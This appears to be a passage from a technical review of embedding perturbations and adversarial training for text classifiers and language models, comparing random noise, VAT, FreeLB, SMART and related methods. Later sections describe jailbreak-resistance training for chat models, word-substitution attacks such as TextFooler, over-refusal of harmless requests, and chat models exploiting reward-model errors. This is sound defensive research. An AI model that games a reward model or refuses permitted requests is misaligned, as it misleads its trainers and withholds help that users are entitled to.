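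Goodfellow and colleagues had already made the argument for images, describing adversarial training as a search for the hardest examples among the noisy ones. They trained two networks on digits with random noise, limited to the same size per pixel as their attack. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the fast-gradient examples, about as many as a network with no special training. After adversarial training, the error rate was 17.9%. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports the same failure on CIFAR-10, where training with even large noise barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy.

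A poor defence can still be a useful regulariser. The first-order effects of noise cancel on average, but the effects of curvature do not. For the KL divergence in VAT, whose Hessian has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_1$ the largest, the average loss under small noise of length $\epsilon$ is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2n} \sum_i \lambda_i \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \lambda_1 \quad \text{for VAT.}$$

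A two-class classifier has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so random noise penalises the same sensitivity as VAT, but about 61,000 times more weakly on an average IMDB review. By this estimate, noise on unlabelled reviews should have almost no effect.

### The controls on film reviews

Miyato and colleagues tested this by replacing their perturbations with Gaussian noise and keeping the rest of the training the same. Sato and colleagues did the same with a random unit vector for each word. The noise replaced the adversarial perturbation in training on labelled reviews, and the virtual adversarial perturbation in training on labelled and unlabelled reviews together. In the second case, the classifier still had to keep its prediction unchanged. The last column gives the improvement from noise as a share of the improvement from the corresponding adversarial method.

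| Reviews with noise | Study | Error without noise | Error with noise | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Miyato and colleagues | 7.39% | 7.20% | 16% |
| Labelled | Sato and colleagues | 7.05% | 6.74% | 33% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | Miyato and colleagues | 7.39% | 6.78% | 41% |
| Labelled and unlabelled | Sato and colleagues | 7.05% | 6.44% | 45% |

On labelled reviews, the improvement in the first study is about 48 reviews out of 25,000, hardly more than the standard error, which fits the argument. With unlabelled reviews, noise lowered the error rate by 0.61 points in both studies, or about 150 reviews. This is too large to be explained by the choice of test reviews, and far more than the estimate above allows.

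The four controls also separate the effect of VAT's adversarial direction from that of its consistency loss on unlabelled text. Moving from random noise on labelled reviews to a consistency loss with random noise on all the reviews lowered the error rate by 0.42 points in the first study and 0.30 in the second. Moving from adversarial training to VAT lowered it by 0.30 and 0.43 points, so the consistency loss helped roughly as much with adversarial perturbations as with random noise. Replacing random noise with the adversarial direction lowered the error rate more, by between 0.62 and 0.99 points. The direction therefore matters most, but a good part of VAT's advantage comes from training the model to make stable predictions on more text.

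It is unclear why noise does so well on unlabelled reviews. The noise may have been larger than the perturbations it replaced. If each word literally received a unit vector of noise, an average review would shift by about 15 in total, three times the $\epsilon$ of 5 that Sato and colleagues used for VAT. But the review would still move only 0.06 units along the gradient. The small-shift estimate may be inaccurate for an LSTM that processes hundreds of words.

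The kind of randomness seems to matter too. Sato and colleagues tried moving each word towards a random choice among its ten nearest neighbours. When training included unlabelled reviews, this lowered the error rate to 6.08%, achieving 71% of VAT's gain. With labelled reviews only, the same method gave 6.69%, barely better than plain noise.

Results on other tasks are less striking. On DBpedia, noise lowered the error rate from 0.90% to 0.85%, nearly half the reduction from adversarial training, but the difference is only 35 texts out of 70,000. In Sato and colleagues' test of detecting grammatical errors, noise raised the score from 39.21 to 39.90, while adversarial training raised it to 42.28. Noise also did little to separate opposites in the embedding table. "Bad" started as the third-nearest word to "good" and was still the sixth-nearest after training with noise on labelled reviews.

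### More noise does not close the gap

In their general paper on VAT, Miyato and colleagues tested whether it beats random noise only because random directions make training erratic, with each draw smoothing the classifier in a different direction. On handwritten digits, the gradient of the noise loss varied up to three times as much, relative to its size, as the gradient of the VAT loss. They averaged nine random draws per update to remove this difference and gave the noise loss its best weight, 7 times VAT's. VAT still had the lower error rate, so they concluded that choosing the worst direction matters in itself.

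With plenty of labels, random noise achieved about the same share of the gain from adversarial perturbations on images as it had on text. On CIFAR-10 with 50,000 labels, noise lowered the error rate from 6.67% to 6.30%, and VAT lowered it to 5.81%. The gap was much wider with only 100 labelled digits, where the error rate was 6.81% with noise and 1.36% with VAT. With 1,000 labelled digits, the error rates were close, at 1.58% and 1.27%.

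### How dropout differs from added noise

Both text studies applied dropout to the embeddings in every model, including the baseline. Their controls therefore measure the effect of adding noise on top of dropout, which is itself a kind of noise. Dropout sets some numbers to zero and divides the others by $p$, the probability of keeping a number, so that the average stays the same.

Dropout and random noise differ mainly in size. With a $p$ of 0.5, dropout either doubles each number in the text's vector or sets it to zero, so the shift is as long as the vector itself, about 247 for an average IMDB review. If dropout treats each number independently, this shift typically moves the review about 1 unit along the gradient. That is a fifth as far as an adversarial perturbation of length 5 moves it, but about fifty times as far as random noise of length 5. Adding such small noise probably does little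 for a model already trained with dropout.

Dropout multiplies the embeddings, while ordinary noise is added to them. Without normalisation, training can weaken the effect of added noise by enlarging the embeddings. This doesn't help against dropout, because the shift it causes grows in proportion to the embeddings.

### Noise in sentence classifiers

Zhang and Yang (2018), in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, compared several kinds of noise on six small datasets, with no unlabelled text. They used convolutional networks and averaged five runs, or ten for a dataset on matching answers to questions, where results were unstable. They created noise by multiplying each number in the embeddings by a random factor close to 1. For adversarial training, they moved these factors along the gradient instead.

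| Perturbation | Change in score across the six datasets |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.1 to +0.3 points |
| Dropout of single numbers | −0.1 to +0.2 points |
| Dropout of whole words | −0.2 to +0.5 points |
| Dropout of one dimension in every word | 0.0 to +0.5 points |
| Adversarial | +0.1 to +0.4 points |

Only the adversarial method helped on all six datasets. Its average gain was 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise, and both gains are tiny. On the film review dataset, a gain of 0.3 points is about three snippets in every thousand.

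The comparison also favored noise. Zhang and Yang applied the setting $\sigma$ to each factor for Gaussian noise but to the length of the whole perturbation for the adversarial method. In a 20-word sentence with 300 numbers per word, the noise is then about 77 times as long at the same $\sigma$. The cosine between the noise and the gradient is typically about 1/77 in size, so the noise typically moved as far along the gradient as the adversarial step did, but in the wrong direction half the time.

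Dropping one dimension from every word at once, as Miyato and colleagues' code does, worked better than dropping numbers independently.

### R3F and the fine-tuning of transformers

The best case for noise in classification comes from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. Their method, R3F, adds a consistency loss to ordinary fine-tuning:

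$$L(\theta) + \lambda \left( \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s+z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[p(\cdot \mid s+z) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\right] \right)$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian or uniform noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra loss. SMART, the closest competing method to R3F, uses gradient ascent to search for the worst $z$. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, a training step takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes with ordinary fine-tuning, 4 with R3F and at least 6 with SMART or FreeLB.

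The table gives the best of ten runs with RoBERTa-Large on development data. The QQP task is to classify whether two questions mean the same thing, and the CoLA task is to classify whether a sentence is grammatical. The scores are accuracies, except for CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Fine-tuning | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
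| Ordinary, longer and with a corrected optimiser | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

R3F matches the adversarial methods here, but Aghajanyan and colleagues took the FreeLB and SMART scores from the original papers, so the training set-ups differed. The margins are also small. SST-2 has 872 development sentences, so a tenth of a point is about one sentence. R3F's median SST-2 run scored 96.2, below the 96.9 of the improved ordinary recipe.

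R3F's gains probably don't come from the noise itself. Aghajanyan and colleagues set its size to 0.00001 per number. For a 30-token sentence in RoBERTa-Large, with 1,024 numbers per token, the whole shift has length of about 0.002, and the KL divergence it causes shrinks with the square of that length. But they also trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. If the two passes through the network use different dropout masks, their predictions differ even without noise, and the extra loss mostly trains the model to make consistent predictions under dropout. In that case, R3F's results would be good evidence for consistency training but not for embedding noise.

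### NEFTune and instruction tuning

Random noise has had its most dramatic result outside classification, in training language models to follow instructions. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise to the embeddings during this training. They drew each component of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the size of an embedding. This gives the whole perturbation a length of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, regardless of the length of the text. They used an $\alpha$ of 5, 10 or 15. The model trains on the noisy input without a consistency loss.

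They scored the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For LLaMA-2-7B trained on the Alpaca instructions, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. On three other training sets, the share rose by 8 to 9 points.

The answers also became much longer, from 375 to 1,062 characters on average in the Alpaca case, and judges tend to like long answers. Length does not seem to explain all of the improvement. For the older LLaMA-1, forcing ordinary answers to a similar length raised the score only from 32.36% to 38.58%, while NEFTune reached 61.99%. But GPT-4's ratings probably exaggerated the benefit. When the researchers compared 140 pairs of answers in random order, they preferred NEFTune in 74.6% of the pairs that were not ties. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, it chose NEFTune in 92.8%.

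Jain and colleagues also tested FreeLB, and random noise scored higher. With ChatGPT as the judge, LLaMA-1 scored 62.30% without perturbations, 63.48% with a tuned FreeLB and 67.45% with NEFTune's noise. This does not contradict the orthogonality argument, which is about raising the loss. Jain and colleagues think noise helps in a different way, by stopping the model from copying the wording and length of its training answers, though they admit they have no conclusive explanation. Embedding growth does not explain the gain, since freezing the embeddings barely changed the result.

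NEFTune left scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning unchanged, which is the more relevant finding for a classifier. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) makes the same criticism. *SymNoise* (2023) reports an even higher AlpacaEval score of 69.04% with noise applied in opposite pairs, but it takes its baseline and NEFTune figures from Jain and colleagues, so it does not replicate their result.

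In *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), adding noise to three selected layers raised Mistral-7B's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 44.34 to 45.84. Other settings did not consistently beat training without noise, and picking the best of many settings tends to make a method look better than it is.

A model can also learn to use the noise instead of ignoring it. *PRISM* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of special tokens and trains a language model so that the noise determines which of several correct answers it gives. This sensitivity would be a fault in a classifier with one correct label per text.

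## Multi-step embedding training of transformers

Miyato and colleagues computed each embedding perturbation from a single gradient. This assumes that the loss keeps rising in the same direction up to the norm bound. In a deep transformer, the gradient may change direction within that distance. Researchers who fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with embedding perturbations therefore took several shorter steps and recomputed the gradient after each one.

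### Projected gradient descent on embeddings

The standard multi-step method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used on images. For a text with embeddings $X$ and correct label $y$, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$ inside the norm bound.
2. Run the model on $X + \delta_t$ and backpropagate the loss to the embeddings, which gives the gradient $g_t$.
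3. Scale $g_t$ to length 1 and move the perturbation by a step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $K$ steps are done.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

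We can illustrate the steps with the earlier logistic classifier, which had weights (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and gave the text a logit of 1.4. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the random start is (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3).

| Perturbation | Length | Logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.40 | 0.22 |
| Random start, $\delta_0$ | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.15 |
| After one step, $\delta_1$ | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.24 |
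| After two steps, $\delta_2$ | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| After three steps, $\delta_3$ | 1.00 (1.16 before projection) | 0.47 | 0.49 |

A single full step from zero raised the loss to 0.51, so PGD does slightly worse here with three times the computation. This classifier is linear, so its gradient always points in the same direction and recomputing it doesn't help. Extra steps help only if the gradient changes direction between steps.

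Ordinary PGD training then runs the model once more, on $X + \delta_K$, to compute the gradient for the weights. With three steps, this takes four forward and four backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary fine-tuning.

### FreeLB keeps the gradients that PGD discards

When backpropagation computes the gradient for the embeddings, it can supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD throws this second gradient away on every step but the last. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", to keep it:

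1. Draw a random $\delta_0$ and set a running total of weight gradients to zero.
2. Run the model on the perturbed text and backpropagate once, which gives both gradients.
3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to the total.
4. Use the embedding gradient to move and project the perturbation, as in PGD.
5. After $K$ rounds, update the weights once, using the total.

The weights therefore train on the average loss over all the perturbations visited:

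$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(\theta, X + \delta_t, y)$$

This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, with $K$ perturbed copies of each text, hence the name.

The sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$, so in the worked example with $K = 3$, FreeLB would train on the losses of 0.15, 0.24 and 0.36 and never use $\delta_3$. Zhu and colleagues set $K$ to 2 or 3, so a third to a half of the training signal comes from the random start. In a real text, that start is almost perpendicular to the gradient and should barely change the loss. The loss there probably substitutes for the loss on the unaltered text, which FreeLB leaves out. With $K = 2$, the only other perturbation is one gradient step from the random start, so FreeLB is close to the one-step method.

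An older shortcut, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation targets weights that have already changed. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks. On CoLA, the grammar task, RoBERTa-Large scored 67.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, 68.8 with FreeAT, 69.7 with PGD and 71.1 with FreeLB. FreeLB scored only 69.3 with a new dropout mask at each step, so about half of its gain depended on using the same mask for all the steps on a batch. These scores are medians of five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point for FreeLB.

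Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a 2,000-step search could raise the loss around texts that all the models classified correctly. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 after PGD and 0.0001 after FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest median on the other two tasks they tested. But the standard deviations were far larger than the medians, so the medians describe the typical text and are a poor guide to the fragile ones.

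### Smoothness losses in SMART and ALUM

PGD and FreeLB train on the correct label. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead adapted virtual adversarial training to fine-tuning and penalised changes in the model's own prediction. It added the same two-way KL divergence as in R3F to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 1, 3 or 5, but took it at the worst perturbation within the norm bound instead of at random noise. The bound limits each number in the embeddings separately. The search for the worst perturbation takes one step from small random noise, because the gradient is zero at the unperturbed embeddings.

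True-label and smoothness losses differ most when the model or the label is wrong. If the model misclassifies a text, a true-label loss pushes the perturbed prediction towards the right answer, while a smoothness loss only pushes the clean and perturbed predictions closer together. If the label is wrong, a true-label loss trains the model on the error a second time. A smoothness loss avoids this because it doesn't use the label.

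SMART's second penalty involves no perturbation. It compares the model's predictions with those made using a moving average of its earlier weights, to stop fine-tuning from changing the model too abruptly.

SMART's perturbations are tiny. Each number in a word embedding changes by at most $\epsilon = 0.00001$, so the perturbation of a whole 30-token sentence in BERT-base has an L2 norm of at most about 0.0015, whereas Zhu and colleagues mostly used bounds of 0.15 to 0.6. R3F's noise was equally small, so SMART's gains may likewise come partly from consistency under dropout.

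#### Smoothness during pretraining

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces ALUM, which drops the moving average and applies the smoothness loss in pretraining as well. When BERT predicts a masked word, several words often fit the gap equally well, which makes the "correct" word a noisy label. Liu and colleagues therefore preferred a smoothness loss to one based on the true label. They gave the smoothness loss a weight of 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning.

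ALUM pretrains BERT-base normally for 500,000 steps and with the extra loss for another 500,000. On MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.8%. A third BERT, trained normally for about as long as ALUM took, reached 85.0%, so the longer training time explains about 0.5 of the 1.3 points gained.

The RoBERTa-Large results are stronger evidence because that model had already been pretrained far more. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised its MNLI accuracy by only 0.1 points, while 100,000 steps with ALUM raised it by 0.7. ALUM also improved BERT's recognition of biomedical names by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three datasets, even though the pretraining text was Wikipedia rather than biomedical text.

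#### A direct comparison on film reviews

For sentiment classification, the true label seems to be the better target. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned BERT with a true-label loss and with a smoothness loss, using three PGD steps for each. On IMDB, accuracy was 93.49% with ordinary fine-tuning, 93.80% with the true-label loss and 93.24% with the smoothness loss. On Rotten Tomatoes, each loss raised accuracy by just over a percentage point.

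The gap was much wider on Yelp reviews for the models trained on Rotten Tomatoes. The true-label loss raised their accuracy from 87.06% to 88.16%, while the smoothness loss lowered it to 81.80%. However, for models trained on IMDB, the smoothness loss did as well on Yelp as the true-label loss, so its failure with Rotten Tomatoes may come from that training set's small size and short snippets.

Both methods roughly doubled the fine-tuning time on IMDB, from 79 minutes to about 160. The increase on Rotten Tomatoes was 70% to 80%.

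### TA-VAT and bounds for each token

FreeLB limits the length of the perturbation over the whole text and draws a new random start for every batch. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, changed both. Their method, TA-VAT, gives each token $i$ its own perturbation $\eta^i$ and its own scale:

$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i_t\|}{\max_j \|\eta^j_t\|}, \qquad \eta^i_{t+1} = n^i \left(\eta^i_t + \alpha \frac{g^i_t}{\|g^i_t\|}\right)$$

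The token with the longest perturbation has a scale of 1, and a token whose perturbation is half as long has a scale of 0.5. TA-VAT then projects the whole set of perturbations back inside a bound for the text, as before. It also keeps an ordinary FreeLB perturbation and adds it to the token perturbations.

Li and Qiu wanted to allow larger perturbations for tokens with large gradients. However, the printed formula scales every token's gradient to length 1, which discards its size. A token is instead allowed a larger perturbation when successive gradients push it in the same direction.

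TA-VAT takes the starting points for its perturbations from a table with one perturbation for every vocabulary entry. When a word such as "boring" appears in a new batch, its perturbation starts where the last one for that word ended. Despite the word "virtual" in its name, TA-VAT trains on the correct label.

Both changes helped on RTE, a small task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-base scored 70.0% without either change, 72.5% with the table, 73.0% with the token bounds and 74.0% with both. Li and Qiu then added the finished table to BERT's embeddings and fine-tuned normally, without perturbations. Accuracy on RTE rose from 63.5% to 72.0%, and even a table learned on CoLA raised it to 70.0%. They concluded that the table holds information useful across tasks. Alternatively, BERT's fine-tuning on RTE may have been going so badly that many changes would have improved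 it.

### The reported gains

The table compares accuracy on the development sets of MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, and RTE, which has 2,500. Extra passes are those beyond the one forward and one backward pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | Loss on the perturbed text | Steps | Extra passes | BERT-base, MNLI / RTE | RoBERTa-Large, MNLI / RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | none | 0 | none | 84.5 / 63.5 | 90.2 / 86.6 |
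| PGD | true label | 2–3 | 2–3 of each | not reported | 90.5 / 87.4 |
| FreeLB | true label, averaged over steps | 2–3 | 1–2 of each | 85.3 / 70.0 | 90.6 / 88.1 |
| SMART | smoothness, two-way KL | 1 | 2 of each, plus 1 forward | 85.6 / 71.2 | 91.1 / 92.0 |
| ALUM | smoothness | 1 | 2 of each, in pretraining | 85.8 / not reported | 90.9 / 87.3 |
| TA-VAT | true label, averaged over steps | 2–3 | 1–2 of each | 85.7 / 74.0 | not reported |

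The FreeLB scores for BERT-base come from Li and Qiu, who reran FreeLB without its dropout strategy, so the scores may understate its performance. Liu and colleagues count only one extra backward pass for ALUM because they treat the final pass through the clean and perturbed texts as a single pass.

Every method beat ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The four methods tested on BERT-base are within half a point of each other, which is too close to rank them.

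The RTE gains look much more impressive but are less reliable. The development set has fewer than 300 pairs, so FreeLB's improvement on RoBERTa-Large over the published baseline amounts to about four more pairs classified correctly. The gains on BERT-base are all measured from the same low score of 63.5%. Li and Qiu report exactly the same baseline figures as Jiang and colleagues, so the two baselines are not independent.

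Jiang and colleagues' own ablation raises a further doubt. On RTE, SMART scored 70.8% without the adversarial loss and 71.2% without the moving-average penalty, compared with 71.2% for the full method. Either part alone was enough to reach about the same score, so perturbations were not essential to the gain. The adversarial loss did matter on MNLI, where removing it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, while removing the moving-average penalty lowered it only to 85.4%.

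The differences are smaller on the hidden test sets. FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of an ensemble of seven RoBERTa-Large models from 88.5 to 88.8. Li and Qiu report a score of 80.9 for TA-VAT but give the baseline as 78.3 in one place and 79.3 in another. Averaging the eight tasks in their test results gives 80.0 for BERT, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for TA-VAT, so TA-VAT leads FreeLB by only 0.3 points.

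Li and Qiu reported IMDB accuracies of 95.0% for BERT, 95.4% for FreeLB and 95.7% for TA-VAT. TA-VAT made 14% fewer errors than BERT, about the same reduction that Miyato and colleagues got from one-step adversarial training of an LSTM. On AG News, the accuracies were 90.0%, 90.5% and 90.9%, respectively. The BERT baseline on AG News was about four points lower than in Meng and colleagues' experiments, so better ordinary fine-tuning might have improved accuracy more than the perturbations did.

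### A cheaper consistency loss at SemEval 2026

A recent competition entry shows how developers weigh these gains against the drawbacks. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa-style transformers to judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of how plausible its conclusion is. In one subtask, the model also had to ignore irrelevant premises. The ranking score combined accuracy with a penalty for judgments influenced by plausibility.

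The ordinary model scored 45.99 on this subtask. Two losses meant to reduce bias lowered the score to 36.42. Adding FreeLB and a squared-error consistency loss raised it to 57.53, and replacing both with a KL consistency loss gave the same score. The KL loss compares the predictions for a simply worded argument and a more complex rewording of it, so it needs no gradient search. Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB because it requires multiple passes, and a larger model trained with the KL loss then scored a perfect 100.

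The tie is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 190 arguments, of which each system misjudged one and the ordinary model misjudged two. The KL loss also relied on a program that could generate reworded arguments with the same logic. A developer working with film reviews would need paraphrases, which may not preserve the reviews' meaning.

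### Training chat models to refuse harmful requests

A chat model produces text instead of a class label, but it also has to decide which requests to refuse, even when they arrive as jailbreak prompts. R2D2, an early adversarial training method, searched for harmful token sequences during training, which required enormous computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the token sequences with embedding perturbations and tested whether the resulting models also resisted attacks made of real text.

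Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$. The refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that". Ten gradient steps find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply more probable, with a bound for each token of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The model then trains on three terms:

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

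The first term makes the refusal more likely under the perturbation, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term uses ordinary conversations, with request $x_u$ and answer $y_u$, to keep the model useful. Without it, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less probable, so Xhonneux and colleagues flattened the first two terms beyond a cut-off. They called this method CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* analyses training with a loss divided in the same way, into an adversarial loss and a utility loss.

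A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model $p$ with the original model $p_0$:

$$\left( \log \frac{p(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the preference for refusing has grown by a fixed margin, $1/(2\beta)$, relative to the original model. Exceeding that margin doesn't reduce the loss further, which helps keep the model from refusing everything. The original model receives the unperturbed request because perturbing its input too made training unstable in early tests.

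#### Safety, helpfulness and compute

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Both methods made the models substantially more resistant to three kinds of text attack, and in the best cases no attack succeeded. This supports the idea that training in the embedding space can protect against real prompts, at least when the perturbations are chosen to produce a specific harmful reply. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, so even a result of no successes is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

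Finding one perturbation took about 1/128 as many passes as R2D2 needed for one token sequence, and the whole training took 1/299 as many. The saving in computation is much larger than the uncertainty in its estimate.

A model's measured helpfulness depends on the test. Earlier tests used a model's chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, to measure safety but not usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues used the template to submit 40 harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model often refused them, while the CAT and CAPO models refused substantially fewer. Xhonneux and colleagues also report that general usefulness held up, though *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the method as sacrificing some effectiveness.

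#### Perturbing an inner layer

Latent adversarial training shifts the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings. Inner layers represent more abstract features, so a shift there might bring out a harmful behaviour even if the developer has no example of a prompt that triggers it. In the original version, the shift only had to raise the training loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses a targeted version aimed at particular harmful behaviours, as Xhonneux and colleagues did.

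That study added the method to ordinary refusal training for Llama2-7B-chat. Other language models generated the harmful requests and replies, and Llama2-7B-chat itself generated the refusals. The researchers checked helpfulness with a knowledge test, a conversation test and a set of harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, which would reveal whether the model had learned to refuse requests because of their style.

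The layer to perturb is another setting to tune. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares perturbing the embeddings of Llama 2 7B with perturbing its fourth layer, which had worked best in earlier experiments. A perturbation at the fourth layer does not affect the layers below it. The vectors at that layer also differ in scale from the embeddings, so the same $\epsilon$ would allow a perturbation of a different relative size.

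#### Combining perturbations with altered text

Later work has moved towards combining the two approaches. *MixAT* (2025) trains chat models on both embedding perturbations and altered prompts. In its experiments, methods using only one of these generalised less well to other attacks, and the combination was significantly more robust than earlier methods. Tamber and colleagues note that it often reduced effectiveness on ordinary tasks.

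Tamber and colleagues found less of a conflict in models that score texts, such as search models and reward models, which rate a chat model's answers during its training. Their PGD took one step from a random start, and they trained on the sum of the clean and perturbed losses. This training raised the average effectiveness of one type of search model from 57.0 to 58.1 and left that of reward models unchanged at 63.3. It also raised the average number of small edits a bad answer needed to fool the reward model from 98 to 148, and training on edited texts as well raised it to 276. PGD alone did not reliably help when someone inserted unrelated sentences, so they also trained on examples of those.

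A more robust reward model can improve the chat model that learns from it, because a chat model in training tends to exploit errors in the reward model's scores. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with one that had received the combined training. An AI judge preferred the second chat model's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. Because the reward model had trained on several kinds of altered input at once, the experiment does not show how much the embedding perturbations contributed.

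## Resistance to word-substitution attacks

Training on embedding perturbations prepares a classifier for changes to embeddings, but an attacker who submits text changes the text itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip training protected a character-level network better than embedding perturbations did, but they tested against character flips. Later studies tested transformers against attacks that replace whole words with near-synonyms, and the results of two of them conflict on whether embedding perturbations help.

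### How the attacks work

A word-substitution attack first finds the words that matter most to the prediction and then replaces them. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes. It then goes through the words from most to least influential, trying each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding table as replacements, until the predicted class changes. It needs only the classifier's scores, so a black-box attacker can use it. BERT-Attack works similarly but gets its candidates from BERT, which predicts words that fit the sentence.

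Both attacks are greedy, choosing replacements one word at a time. With 50 candidates for each word, a 44-word news article has about $10^{75}$ possible versions, but a greedy attack needs at most about 50 × 44 = 2,200 queries to the classifier.

An attacker who may rewrite every word can defeat almost any classifier, so a fair comparison needs limits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences under the same four:

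- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, which is about 13 words in an average article and 21 in an average review.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

Clean accuracy was measured on the whole test set, and the attacks were run on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. On AG News, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 94.5% to 19.1%. The attack success rate was 79.6%, higher than the 75.4-point drop in accuracy because it excludes texts that the classifier already got wrong. Queries were also counted, since a defence that slows an attack has some value even if the attack eventually succeeds.

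The similarity rule is only a rough check on whether an altered text keeps its meaning, so Hauser and colleagues' doubts about synonym attacks apply to these scores too.

### FreeLB++ and larger perturbations

The table gives Li and colleagues' accuracies for BERT, on clean texts and then under each attack.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
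|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Crafted texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
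| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ is a variant of FreeLB that removes the norm bound and takes more gradient steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step can lengthen the perturbation by at most the step size $\alpha$, so without the norm bound, the number of steps $t$ still limits the perturbation's growth to $t\alpha$. The extra steps make training much slower, since FreeLB normally takes two or three.

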